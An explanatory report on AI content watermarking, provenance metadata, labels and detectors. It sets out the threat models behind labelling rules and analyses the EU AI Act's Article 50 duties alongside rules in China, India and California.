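# Which harms AI watermarking, provenance and labelling rules are built to prevent, and which they miss

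## How AI content is marked and labelled, and what a threat model is

Generative AI is software that produces images, sound, video and text on request, and much of its output now passes for a recording of something real. Governments have responded with transparency rules. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to put a machine-readable signal in its output, and requires some users to tell viewers when a realistic image or clip is artificial. China and California have their own rules. Large social media platforms tell users what they must disclose, and an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains an open technical standard for recording where a file came from.

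All of these measures are based on the idea that people are harmed less if they can find out that AI made what they are looking at. Whether this is true depends on the harm, who is causing it and what the viewer does with the information.

A *marking* is a signal in a file, or attached to it, for machines to read, while a *label* is a notice that people can see or hear. A marking can work perfectly without anyone learning that it is there.

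### The four tools

Signed provenance metadata, which users see under the name Content Credentials, is a record that travels with a file. According to C2PA, a camera or image generator that follows its standard writes a manifest when it creates a file. The manifest lists when and how the file was made, any later edits and whether AI was used. The software also computes a hash of the content, a string of digits that changes if the file is altered at all, and adds it to the manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the right software can later recompute the hash and check the signature against the matching public key. If both match, the file has not changed since signing, and the checker knows whose key signed it.

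A valid record is not evidence that a picture is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, points out that people can trust the content only as far as they trust the signer.

A watermark is embedded in the pixels, sound or words of the content. An encoder changes the content slightly, in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a decoder can recover the pattern later, often even after someone has cropped or compressed the file. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards institute, treats the lack of a separate channel that software could discard as the defining feature of a watermark. But embedding information this way limits how much a watermark can hold. Many hold little more than a statement that a particular system made the content, or an identity number that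 points to a fuller record on a server. If a file is separated from its provenance record, that number can be used to find the record again. NIST also notes that a hidden watermark is useless unless someone runs a detector for it.

Visible labels are the only one of the four tools that ordinary viewers see directly. Some come from the platform's software, which reads a marking and displays a notice. Others come from the uploader. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes the upload toggles, disclosure fields and advertising options through which platforms ask people to declare AI use. But *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only eight of the 14 platforms with rules on disclosing AI content also gave creators a labelling system.

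Detectors are classifiers trained to recognise the traces that generators leave, so they do not need content to be marked in advance. They can miss synthetic content or flag genuine content as fake. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on output from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research that put the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors below 70% on hard test sets.

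Even a detector that is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and genuine posts will raise many false alarms when most posts are genuine. If 100 out of 1,000 posts are synthetic, it flags 95 of the synthetic posts and 45 of the genuine ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. Young and colleagues add that people trust a good detector more, so its remaining mistakes do more damage.

### One image, from generator to viewer

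Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of a flooded high street. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company attaches a signed C2PA record to such images and embeds SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. Nothing visible in the picture shows its origin, but OpenAI says users can get a visible watermark by asking for one in the prompt.

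A screenshot, a resize or a change of format can drop the signed record before anyone else sees the file. The watermark is more likely to survive.

When the person posts the picture on Instagram, Meta, which owns the platform, checks it for industry-standard signals. If a signal indicates that AI created the image, Meta labels the post "AI info". If the signal indicates only that AI modified the image, the label appears only in the post's options menu. The uploader can also declare the picture as AI-made. Meta may require this declaration for photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not for still images. So if the picture has no signal that Meta can read and the uploader doesn't declare it, it appears without a label, and the uploader has broken no Meta labelling requirement. If the watermark is gone too, a detector is the only one of the four tools that can still be used on the picture.

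Viewers who are suspicious of an image can still check it. OpenAI runs a public page that checks uploaded images for its own signals, and Google (2026) is extending checks for SynthID and Content Credentials from its Gemini app to Search and Chrome. Only a positive result is informative, because an image with no detected signals may predate them, come from another company's generator, or have lost its marks. OpenAI's page therefore draws no conclusion when it finds nothing.

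Platforms can label the same AI image differently. Young and colleagues show one image, signed in February 2026, as it appeared on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically, while the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed a label after the uploader had opted in. Labelling can also depend on the format of the marking. *AI disclosure on social media*, by IPTC, the press body that maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, describes a March 2026 test by the publication Indicator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the content from OpenAI's models. Meta's own generator records an image's origin in a different metadata field, and Instagram recognised some of its images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

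### The chain a label depends on

For a label to prevent a harm, five things have to happen in order:

1. The person makes the content with a tool that marks it.
2. The mark survives editing, saving and uploading.
3. A platform reads the mark and shows a label.
4. The viewer notices the label.
5. The viewer judges or acts differently as a result.

The first two links are not needed if the uploader honestly declares that the content is AI-generated or a detector correctly identifies it. Otherwise, all five links must hold, and the label works with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where p₁ is the probability that the first link holds, p₂ is the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on. If each probability is 90%, the label works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

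Real links can be weaker than that. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded content from ten popular AI tools, with the standard signals intact, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of it. The other 39% was lost at the third link alone, under favourable conditions, since the researchers had made sure the first two links held.

The fourth link is harder to see from outside. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times and users clicked or otherwise acted on them a little over 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 displays. Neither figure shows how many people noticed the labels, because a person can read a two-word label and scroll on, and Meta counts a "view" whenever the label appears on a screen.

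The average marking rate across all content can also be badly misleading about the content that matters. Most people who make pictures with AI have no reason to hide it, so their pictures may nearly always be marked. Someone who sets out to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark, and Young and colleagues assume that malicious content from open-source models will carry none. A rule could therefore achieve a very high marking rate across the internet and a rate near zero among the items it was written for, so assessing it requires knowing whose content it targets.

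### Marking the synthetic and certifying the authentic

The technology that marks AI content can also let a camera sign what it records. In the standard example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera or phone creates a manifest when the user takes a photograph. The manifest contains details of the device, a thumbnail and hashes that tie it to that image. Google's Pixel 10 phone does this in its built-in camera app, and TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that recent Pixel models will do the same for video.

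Young and colleagues trace C2PA partly to a Microsoft Research prototype meant to certify that a news report had reached its audience unaltered. Disclosing AI content was a later extension. Young and colleagues now expect attention to return to certification, and write that a priority must be "certifying reality itself".

The two uses share a file format, but the person holding the file has different incentives in each. A marking on synthetic content has to stay in place even when the holder wants it gone. A certificate on a genuine photograph helps the holder, who wants to be believed and will take care to keep it. An attacker only needs to remove a marking, but has to forge a certificate or misuse a real signing key, which is usually harder.

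A missing label can also mean different things, depending on the aim of the scheme. Where the aim is to mark AI content, viewers may take an unmarked picture for a real one, an inference that researchers call *implied authenticity*. Where the aim is to certify genuine content, viewers may take an uncertified picture for a fake, which would most harm people whose cameras cannot sign their pictures. C2PA's explainer includes the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and the answer begins "Maybe." It also says that C2PA does not intend to create a two-tier system, but the standard cannot control how the public interprets missing credentials.

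Neither use helps against a genuine photograph with a false caption. A certificate would correctly show that the file is authentic, but the caption would still deceive the viewer.

### What a threat model is

Security engineers call a statement of what they are defending, and against whom, a *threat model*. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of common practice in the field, lists four questions: what the system is, how it could fail, how its makers will respond and whether that response was good enough. For rules about AI content, it helps to be more specific about what can go wrong and to add a question that software engineers can often leave out: who has to act on the label for it to work? Unlike a lock, a label doesn't stop an attacker, and can work only through somebody else's decision. NIST similarly writes that these methods affect society only through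 the people and organisations that adopt or interact with them.

That gives five questions, here with answers for two invented cases.

| Question | Faked recording of a candidate | Cloned voice on the telephone |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting? | Voters' beliefs about the candidate | A parent's savings |
| Who attacks? | A political opponent, or a prankster | A fraudster |
| With what abilities? | Any voice generator, including one that adds no mark | The same, and a sample of the child's voice |
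| Through which channel? | A public post on a platform | A private call |
| Which decision, by which person, should the measure change? | A voter's decision to believe or share the clip | The parent's decision to send money |

The same AI technique could be used in both columns. In the first, a label could at least appear on the post, where people could read it. In the second, there is no post or platform, and a watermark in the audio wouldn't help the parent unless the phone checked for one during the call.

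Legislators seldom write such answers down. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 bills and laws from the United States and the European Union, dating from January 2022 to January 2025, seven of which had passed. Of these, 26 put the duty to disclose on the people who use AI tools and 14 put it on the companies that provide them. Of the 14 that required some hidden form of disclosure, only two mentioned how anyone would detect it. Read literally, the other 12 would accept a watermark that nobody can find. The only technical property that any of the documents named was robustness, meaning resistance to removal. Ten named it, but none of them specified which kinds of alteration a mark should withstand.

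The drafters presumably took it for granted that somebody would build watermark detectors and that platforms would run them. Here, an "implicit assumption" is something that must be true for a rule to reduce the harm it names, whether or not anyone had it in mind when drafting. For example, a rule that requires users to label election deepfakes can reduce deception only if the people posting them comply, or if someone can catch those who don't. An assumption like this can be tested without knowing what legislators privately believed.

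Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the problem. Legal texts and technical specifications show what a measure requires and which attackers its designers considered. Incident records show who has done harm and how, but only in cases that someone noticed and reported. Audits test whether marks and labels appear, experiments test whether they change people's judgments or behaviour, and measurements of volume show how much content there is to label.

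## What the European Union's rules say they are for

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out the marking and labelling duties, and recitals 132 to 136, in the Act's preamble, give the legislators' reasons for them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain whom the article binds and what counts as a deepfake. The Guidelines are the Commission's reading of the law and are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) describes how companies can comply.

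Together these documents contain most of the information a threat model would include, but readers have to assemble it from definitions, exemptions and examples.

### The harms and the duties

Article 50 imposes duties on *providers*, who put AI systems on the market, and *deployers*, who use them under their own authority for anything other than purely personal purposes. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark the output of generative AI. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They must also tell people when a system is used to infer their emotions or sort them by biometric traits, a duty that mainly concerns privacy.

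In paragraph 9 of the Guidelines, the European Commission lists impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud as risks that the duties should reduce. It also mentions wider effects on democratic processes and trust in society. It explains the mechanism in one sentence: telling people that AI made something "will help them take informed decisions" and help to protect trust in information generally. The Commission cites the Act's recitals for this, but no research.

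It doesn't assign each harm to a duty, but its explanations of the individual duties suggest these pairings:

| Harm | Duties that bear on it most | Who has to act on the information |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Deepfake labels, chatbot notices | The person who might take the imitation for the real thing |
| Deception | Marking, deepfake labels | A viewer who sees a label or checks a file |
| Misinformation | Deepfake labels, labels on public-interest text | A reader deciding what to believe or share |
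| Manipulation at scale | Marking, chatbot notices | Platforms and researchers who can scan for marks in bulk |
| Fraud | Chatbot notices, deepfake labels | The target, before paying |
| Damage to democratic processes | Deepfake and text labels, marking | Voters, and large platforms that assess election risks |
| Loss of trust in society | Marking, with free detection | Anyone who wants to check where content came from |

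Manipulation at scale fits least well, because the duties apply to each output separately and none depends on how many there are.

Providers must build marks and notices into their systems, so these are present even when the user means harm. A fraudster who runs a scam through a compliant chatbot, for example, has to deal with a system designed to disclose that it is a machine. The deployer's duty is weaker against such people because a label appears only if the deployer adds it. The Commission counts any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit as professional, so someone who clones voices to steal money for a living is a deployer and is legally required to tell their victims that the voice is fake.

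The Commission's examples of deployers are mostly ordinary businesses, such as a newspaper, an advertising company and a firm that makes a video of its chief executive for the staff. The labelling duty makes most sense as a rule for professionals like these, who could mislead people by accident with realistic content, or might leave off a label because it looks ugly. The threat of a large fine gives them a good reason to comply. It gives an anonymous propagandist abroad much less reason, although the duty formally covers people outside the EU who expect their deepfakes to circulate there.

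### Marks for machines

Under Article 50(2), a provider's marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues write that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements today, so companies that sign the Code must normally use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

Plain text gets less protection. It can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no watermark. Shorter text is exempt because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability, though the drafters expect the threshold to fall. Many social media posts, product reviews and scam messages are short enough to be exempt. A deployer who publishes a short AI-written text about public affairs may still have to label it, since the labelling duty has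 no such threshold.

Some companies have begun to explain how they will handle AI-generated text. Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its Claude models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

The Code is much more specific about robustness than the bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues reviewed. Marks and detectors have to keep working when content is compressed, screenshotted, cropped, mirrored, changed in pitch, printed and scanned, or filmed from a screen. For text, the list includes paraphrasing and translation into another language and back.

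Bontcheva and colleagues also require companies to test against deliberate attacks, naming copying, removal, regeneration and modification. Someone could copy a mark from an AI image to a genuine photograph to make the photograph look fake. In a regeneration attack, someone runs the content through another AI model so that it looks much the same but loses the watermark. Each company chooses which attacks to test for, based on which are "plausible real-world threats" to its type of content where that content circulates.

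The Code sets no numerical pass mark, and companies can rely on internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. In effect, each company writes its own threat model, and two signatories could both comply after preparing for quite different attackers. All the listed attacks start from a system that adds marks. The test doesn't cover an attacker whose generator never added one, because each provider is responsible only for its own output.

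The European Commission writes that a provider who adds marks without supplying detectors has not complied. The Code requires signatories to offer detection free of charge, and to offer it to the general public wherever the public may see the content. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if detection is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free and unlimited access. Companies may limit detection of watermarks in plain text to verified experts, since the results are less dependable.

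By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector. They might label content with a readable "signpost" showing which detector to use, or build a shared service. Until they do, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another.

Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For marks, the European Commission takes this to mean when a person opens the detector to verify something. Someone who scrolls past a marked video without suspecting anything learns nothing from the mark, yet the provider has still complied with the law. Marking therefore helps only people who already have doubts, unless a platform or browser checks for them.

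### What counts as a deepfake

Deployers must label deepfakes in a way people can see or hear without special tools, and can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. The Code offers a free EU icon made of the letters "AI", with versions that add "generated" or "modified". On a video, the icon should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound.

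Bontcheva and colleagues report that people who compared icon designs in tests in several member states found the versions with an explicit word, such as "modified", clearer and easier to notice. They do not report whether viewers were deceived less often.

The duty depends on a definition with four parts, which the European Commission works through in paragraphs 113 to 116:

1. The content must *resemble* its subject. A high degree of similarity is enough, and the two need not be identical.
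2. The subject must be *existing*. The Commission reads this very broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person qualifies.
3. The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entity" covers animals, so this excludes very little.
4. The content would *falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful*.

The Commission reads "existing" broadly because the rule is meant to prevent deception, and an invented flood victim can deceive people as well as a real politician can. The Commission excludes only things that defy nature and could not mislead anyone, and gives the example of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

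The fourth part is the hardest to apply. If children or elderly people will foreseeably see the content, it may be enough that they would take it for real. The setting, the message and the audience's expectations also count, but the deployer's intention and an average viewer's reaction do not. Minor edits, such as correcting colour or removing a passer-by from the background, usually don't turn a genuine picture into a deepfake, though the Commission is stricter about news photographs.

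Some of the Commission's examples fall close to the line:

| A deepfake | Not a deepfake |
|---|---|
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees | Mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's presenters discussing the news | A cloned voice for a fictional character, if nobody is deceived about the narrator |
| An advertisement that makes a product look better than it is | A real car against an AI-made background, if the car itself is shown accurately |
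| A fully AI-generated actor in a film | A real actor in front of an AI-made prairie |

The deepfake test covers content whose origin people could mistake, whether or not the mistake would hurt anyone. An AI-generated video of a chief executive announcing good results is a deepfake if the executive never recorded it, even if the executive approved every word and the results are real. A vicious cartoon full of lies might need no label, because nobody would mistake it for a recording.

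It also means that if people in a particular setting don't expect content to be authentic, the content may not meet the fourth part of the definition, and the duty would then not apply. This makes sense if the harm comes from people being fooled. But if someone puts a woman's face into a pornographic video for an audience that knows it is fake, the duty may not apply, and a label would not help her anyway. EU law now deals with that case with a ban. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) says that since 2 December 2026 the law has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is more than twice the one for a missing label.

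### Text, art and satire

The European Commission applies the labelling duty to text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read and that informs them about politics, health, public safety or another matter of public interest. This includes an AI-written storm warning from a weather service, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

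A large exception lets a deployer omit the label if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission wants this to be real work by somebody who knows the subject, including at least fact-checking. A spell-check or a review by a second AI system doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after an editor signs off the text.

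The concern behind this rule seems to be machine-written text that nobody answers for. That is reasonable, because a newspaper that prints a false AI-written story can be sued or made to correct it. But readers can't tell whether an unlabelled AI-written article is exempt or illegal. Under the Code, publishers who rely on the exception need a general policy and a named contact, but don't have to document the review of each text. A propaganda site could name an editor and claim that the editor checks everything, and a regulator would then have to show that the checking was a sham.

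The rules are lighter for art and satire. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Code allows a cinema or gallery to do this on a ticket or in a leaflet, and a film to do it in the credits. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. The normal rules apply if viewers might be unsure whether something is satire, or if a work is partly informative.

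The Commission tightened its example of satire between the draft of May 2026 and the final version in July. The draft described an altered image of a politician in a scene "clearly meant to criticise" certain policies. In the final version, the scene has to criticise them humorously.

These arrangements assume that people see the work in its original setting. A clip cut from a satirical programme and reposted can lose the programme's opening notice. The Commission does not expect deployers to consider people beyond the reasonably foreseeable audience whom third parties might reach when they assess whether content is a deepfake. The Code recommends repeated labels on ordinary deepfake videos because they survive in screenshots and clips, but a notice that a satirist puts beside the video lacks that protection.

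### Who has no duty to label

Article 50(4) does not bind people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The scope of this exemption was open to argument until July 2026. In May, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) interpreted it narrowly, excluding any deepfake that was made public and might affect debate on a matter of public interest. Under the draft, for example, a resident who made a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and shared it on social media would have to label it.

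The final version no longer mentions the mayor. In paragraph 19, the European Commission exempts deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. It also drops the draft's statement that criminal activity can't count as purely personal. The Commission doesn't explain either change, beyond a general remark that comments on the draft informed the final text. The new reading is arguably closer to the ordinary meaning of "non-professional", and it saves millions of people from having to study a four-part definition before they post a joke. But it also exempts anyone who makes a deepfake of a politician out of conviction or mischief, as long as they aren't doing it for an employer or earning income from it.

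Article 50 also doesn't cover hosting platforms that only distribute what other people have made. Under paragraph 16, the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help users detect AI content, but they are not liable under the AI Act if they don't. A platform does have duties if it offers its own generator or uses AI to make its own advertising.

A complete open-source system that generates images must mark them, like any other system. Under paragraph 24, someone who supplies only components, such as a model that others can build into a system, has no such duty, though the Commission encourages these suppliers to build marking in anyway. In principle, the duty passes to whoever turns the components into a working system and puts it into service, but that person or company may be impossible to find.

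Suppose the resident uses a commercial generator to make a video in which the mayor appears to take a bribe, and posts it. The generator's provider must mark the video, but the resident doesn't have to label it, and the AI Act doesn't require the platform to read the mark. So Article 50 doesn't require any of them to show viewers a notice. If the resident instead builds a generator at home from open-source components, the video may have no mark for the platform to read.

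Of the five links that a label depends on, Article 50 makes the first compulsory for providers and sets standards for the second. It leaves the third voluntary for platforms, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that many labels go missing there.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

A defender of the AI Act can answer this criticism by saying that the Act should not be judged in isolation. The Digital Services Act already regulates platforms, and the European Commission presents marking partly as a way to help them comply with it. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include damage to elections and public debate, for example through disinformation.

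The measure in Article 35(1)(k) comes close to being the missing third link. A platform can prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, and can give users an easy way to declare them. This is broader than the AI Act's labelling duty because it also covers fakes made without AI, such as a picture faked by hand. It also applies to what the platform shows, so it doesn't matter that the resident was acting in a personal capacity.

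The measure in Article 35(1)(k) is well suited to a fake video of a politician that spreads on Facebook or TikTok, but less so to other cases. It is one option on a list, and a platform may try to reduce the risk in another way. These duties don't apply to smaller platforms or to a cloned voice on the telephone. A real photograph with a false caption is neither generated nor manipulated, so the measure doesn't cover it, although the wider duty to address disinformation might.

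Other laws cover some of the harms that Article 50 misses. Consumer law forbids misleading advertising, and data protection and personality rights can protect people whose face or voice someone has used. The European Commission notes that a label doesn't make illegal content legal. A platform that receives a complaint about a labelled deepfake has to judge it as it would any other complaint. For abuse, defamation and fraud, these laws may do more than Article 50, because they address the injury directly and don't rely on anyone reading a notice.

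### A label about origin

The EU's labels tell people only that AI made or changed the content. Bontcheva and colleagues write that disclosure is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". This makes the EU's label a *process label*, which describes how content was made, rather than a *harm label*, which would warn that it may mislead.

Deception and misinformation are among the harms the rules are meant to prevent, but a label only identifies content as made by AI. The viewer has to infer that the content shouldn't be relied on, and whether that inference is sensible depends on the content. It usually is for a video of a minister taking a bribe, because people would treat the video as evidence that the event took place, and an AI-generated video is worthless as evidence. The inference is much less sensible for text. An AI-written storm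 warning may be accurate, and the label doesn't help the reader decide whether to stay indoors.

There is a decent case for labels that state only a file's origin. The maker knows how the file was made, and a regulator can sometimes check. Whether it misleads is often disputed, and few people would want a government to require labels on political speech based on whether it is true. A uniform notice also means companies don't have to judge whether each item they publish is misleading. The drawback is that the same "AI" label appears on the chief executive's greeting and on the faked bribe, if the fake is labelled at all, so viewers who see many labels on harmless content have little reason to pay attention when the content is harmful.

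### Dates, fines and early enforcement

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after the Commission published the final text of its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that applied from 27 July according to Mayer Brown (2026), allowed more time for only one duty. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that period is now over. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes from before 2 August. Whether the labelling duty covers a public-interest text depends on when the text was published.

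The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model.

Signing the Code is voluntary. On its page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission says enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the law, and can expect more questions. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both judged the Code adequate in July. Signing it still isn't conclusive proof that a company has obeyed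 the law.

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, the same law firm reports in *Always read the label*. Google is one of them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). Others have hesitated. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, while Reed Smith finds that several of the Code's expectations go well beyond the wording of Article 50. Both can be right, because the Act requires only that marks be "robust", and the Code spells out what that means.

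There is little enforcement to judge the rules by. Soon after the August deadline, Reed Smith wrote as though market surveillance authorities had yet to act, and said scrutiny of synthetic content came mainly from consumer and data protection authorities. By early December, the marking duty had applied to older generators for only a few days.

### From stated purpose to effect

Legal texts establish who must act and who need not. The change to the mayor example shows that the Commission considered a wider duty and gave it up. The texts also reveal unstated assumptions, such as that a person who uses a detector already has some reason to be suspicious.

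The rules' stated aims are poor evidence that the rules work. The Commission's claim that information about origin will help people make informed decisions is a prediction about human behaviour, and adopting the Guidelines did not test it. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, raises the same doubt about elections. Kovalchuk expects the rules to improve transparency and accountability, but asks whether this will make democracies more resilient, and argues that the rules can't deal with the broader threats on their own.

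The Commission plans to revise the Guidelines based on experience, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. What they learn will depend on what they measure. Bontcheva and colleagues consider a marking system effective when people can access and understand its detection results, but they give no number for this. A provider could fully meet that standard while people lost as much money to voice-cloning scams as before.

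## What laws in China, India and the United States assume

The EU's AI Act lets platforms ignore the marks it requires generators to add. China and India don't allow this, and California will stop allowing it for large platforms in January 2027. China, India and California differ on how much synthetic content needs a label and on what a platform should do with an unmarked file. Many US states have separate laws on election deepfakes, and a federal court has struck down two of California's.

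### China: notices for viewers, records for investigators

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. According to the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025), they are meant to promote healthy AI development and protect people's lawful rights and the public interest, which could cover almost any harm. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the internet regulator's head of technology describes the problem more specifically as people using AI to fabricate and spread false information.

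One prominent victim was Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos that used a clone of his voice to complain about traffic jams and holidays and to make vulgar insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views.

Companies that run generators must put a marking in each file's metadata that includes the company's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Visible or audible labels are required only for certain services, which OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* summarises as those likely to confuse the public. A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, took effect on the same day as the measures. It requires lettering on an image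 to be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, and it allows audio to carry a pattern of tones that spells "AI" in Morse code.

Platforms have to check uploads, and the wording of the notice depends on what they find:

1. If the metadata contains a marking, the notice says that the content is AI-generated.
2. If there is no marking but the uploader declares AI use, the notice says that the content may be AI-generated.
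3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

Uploaders must declare synthetic content, and the measures have no exemption like the EU's for people acting in a personal capacity. The measures also ban anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. The ban on fabricating labels would cover someone who puts an AI label on a genuine photograph to discredit it.

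China's labelling rules seem intended to help the authorities find out who made a file, as well as to inform viewers. Article 9 lets users ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree after explaining the user's responsibilities, but must keep logs for at least six months. This exception is harder to explain if labels exist only to inform viewers, because people who intend to deceive have the most reason to ask for an unlabelled copy. Platforms must also add their own code and reference number to the generator's in the metadata, which helps with tracing. Article 12 tells companies to share label information to help fight crime.

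China's measures are meant to influence both viewers and uploaders. A viewer who sees a label may not believe the video, and an uploader who knows the file is traceable may not post it. The threat of being traced should work best on people in China who use Chinese services. It does much less to deter people abroad, or people running open-source generators that keep no logs.

The measures set no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves regulators to punish violations under other laws.

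### India: a ban on deceptive fakes, and labels for the rest

India's amendment to its IT Rules, which govern online platforms, took effect on 20 February 2026. According to SCC Online (2026), a legal news service, it covers sound, images and video that are created or altered by computer to appear real, and that depict a person or event in a way viewers probably couldn't tell from the real thing. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a convincing fake made by hand in Photoshop counts too.

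Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes that the definition leaves out AI-written text. Yet in August 2026 a minister told parliament that the threat from deepfakes included synthetic text, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

The October 2025 draft was broader than the final rules. Tattle (2025), an Indian group that works on online misinformation, objected that the draft would cover someone who brightened a photograph or added a filter. The final rules exclude routine good-faith edits, ordinary documents and teaching materials that contain no false record, and changes made only for purposes such as accessibility or translation. The draft would also have required labels to cover 10% of the content. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports that the final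 version requires only a "prominent" label.

India's rules require companies that offer AI generators to use technical measures to stop people from making illegal material, including child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Only lawful content outside these categories, such as a realistic AI newsreader, gets a label and permanent metadata. A faked video of a minister taking a bribe would need a label in the EU if its maker was a deployer, while in India the generator should block it.

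The boundary between the ban and the labelling duty is unclear because the rules define synthetic content partly by its realism. If officials judge a video without its label, almost any realistic fake of a real person might be illegal. If they take the label into account, adding one might make the same fake lawful, and whether it deceives people would depend on whether they notice the label.

The largest social media platforms must ask every uploader whether a post is synthetic and use technical tools to verify the answer before publishing the post. According to *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* on the government portal Vikaspedia, platforms also have three hours to take down unlawful content after a court order or official notice, and two hours to act on complaints about nudity or impersonation. They can suspend users who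 post such content and, where the law requires, identify them to a victim.

A platform that knowingly lets violations through may lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post. This gives platforms a stronger reason to act against violations than to avoid mistakes, since they are unlikely to face serious consequences for wrongly removing a joke. Singh reports concerns that platforms will rely on automated systems and take down parody and political commentary.

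India's IT ministry may also gain more control over how platforms carry out these duties. An official said in August that the ministry might issue a rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories and standard procedures or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

### California: marks in every generator

California created its AI Transparency Act in 2024 with Senate Bill 942 (SB 942). In 2025, Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853) extended the Act to platforms, websites that host AI models, and camera makers. The rules for AI generators took effect on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000 rewrote them less than two months later.

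*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the state's three-step plan to label all AI content "fake", label a large share of real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. The text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), lists fraud, extortion, and misinformation about health and elections among the harms.

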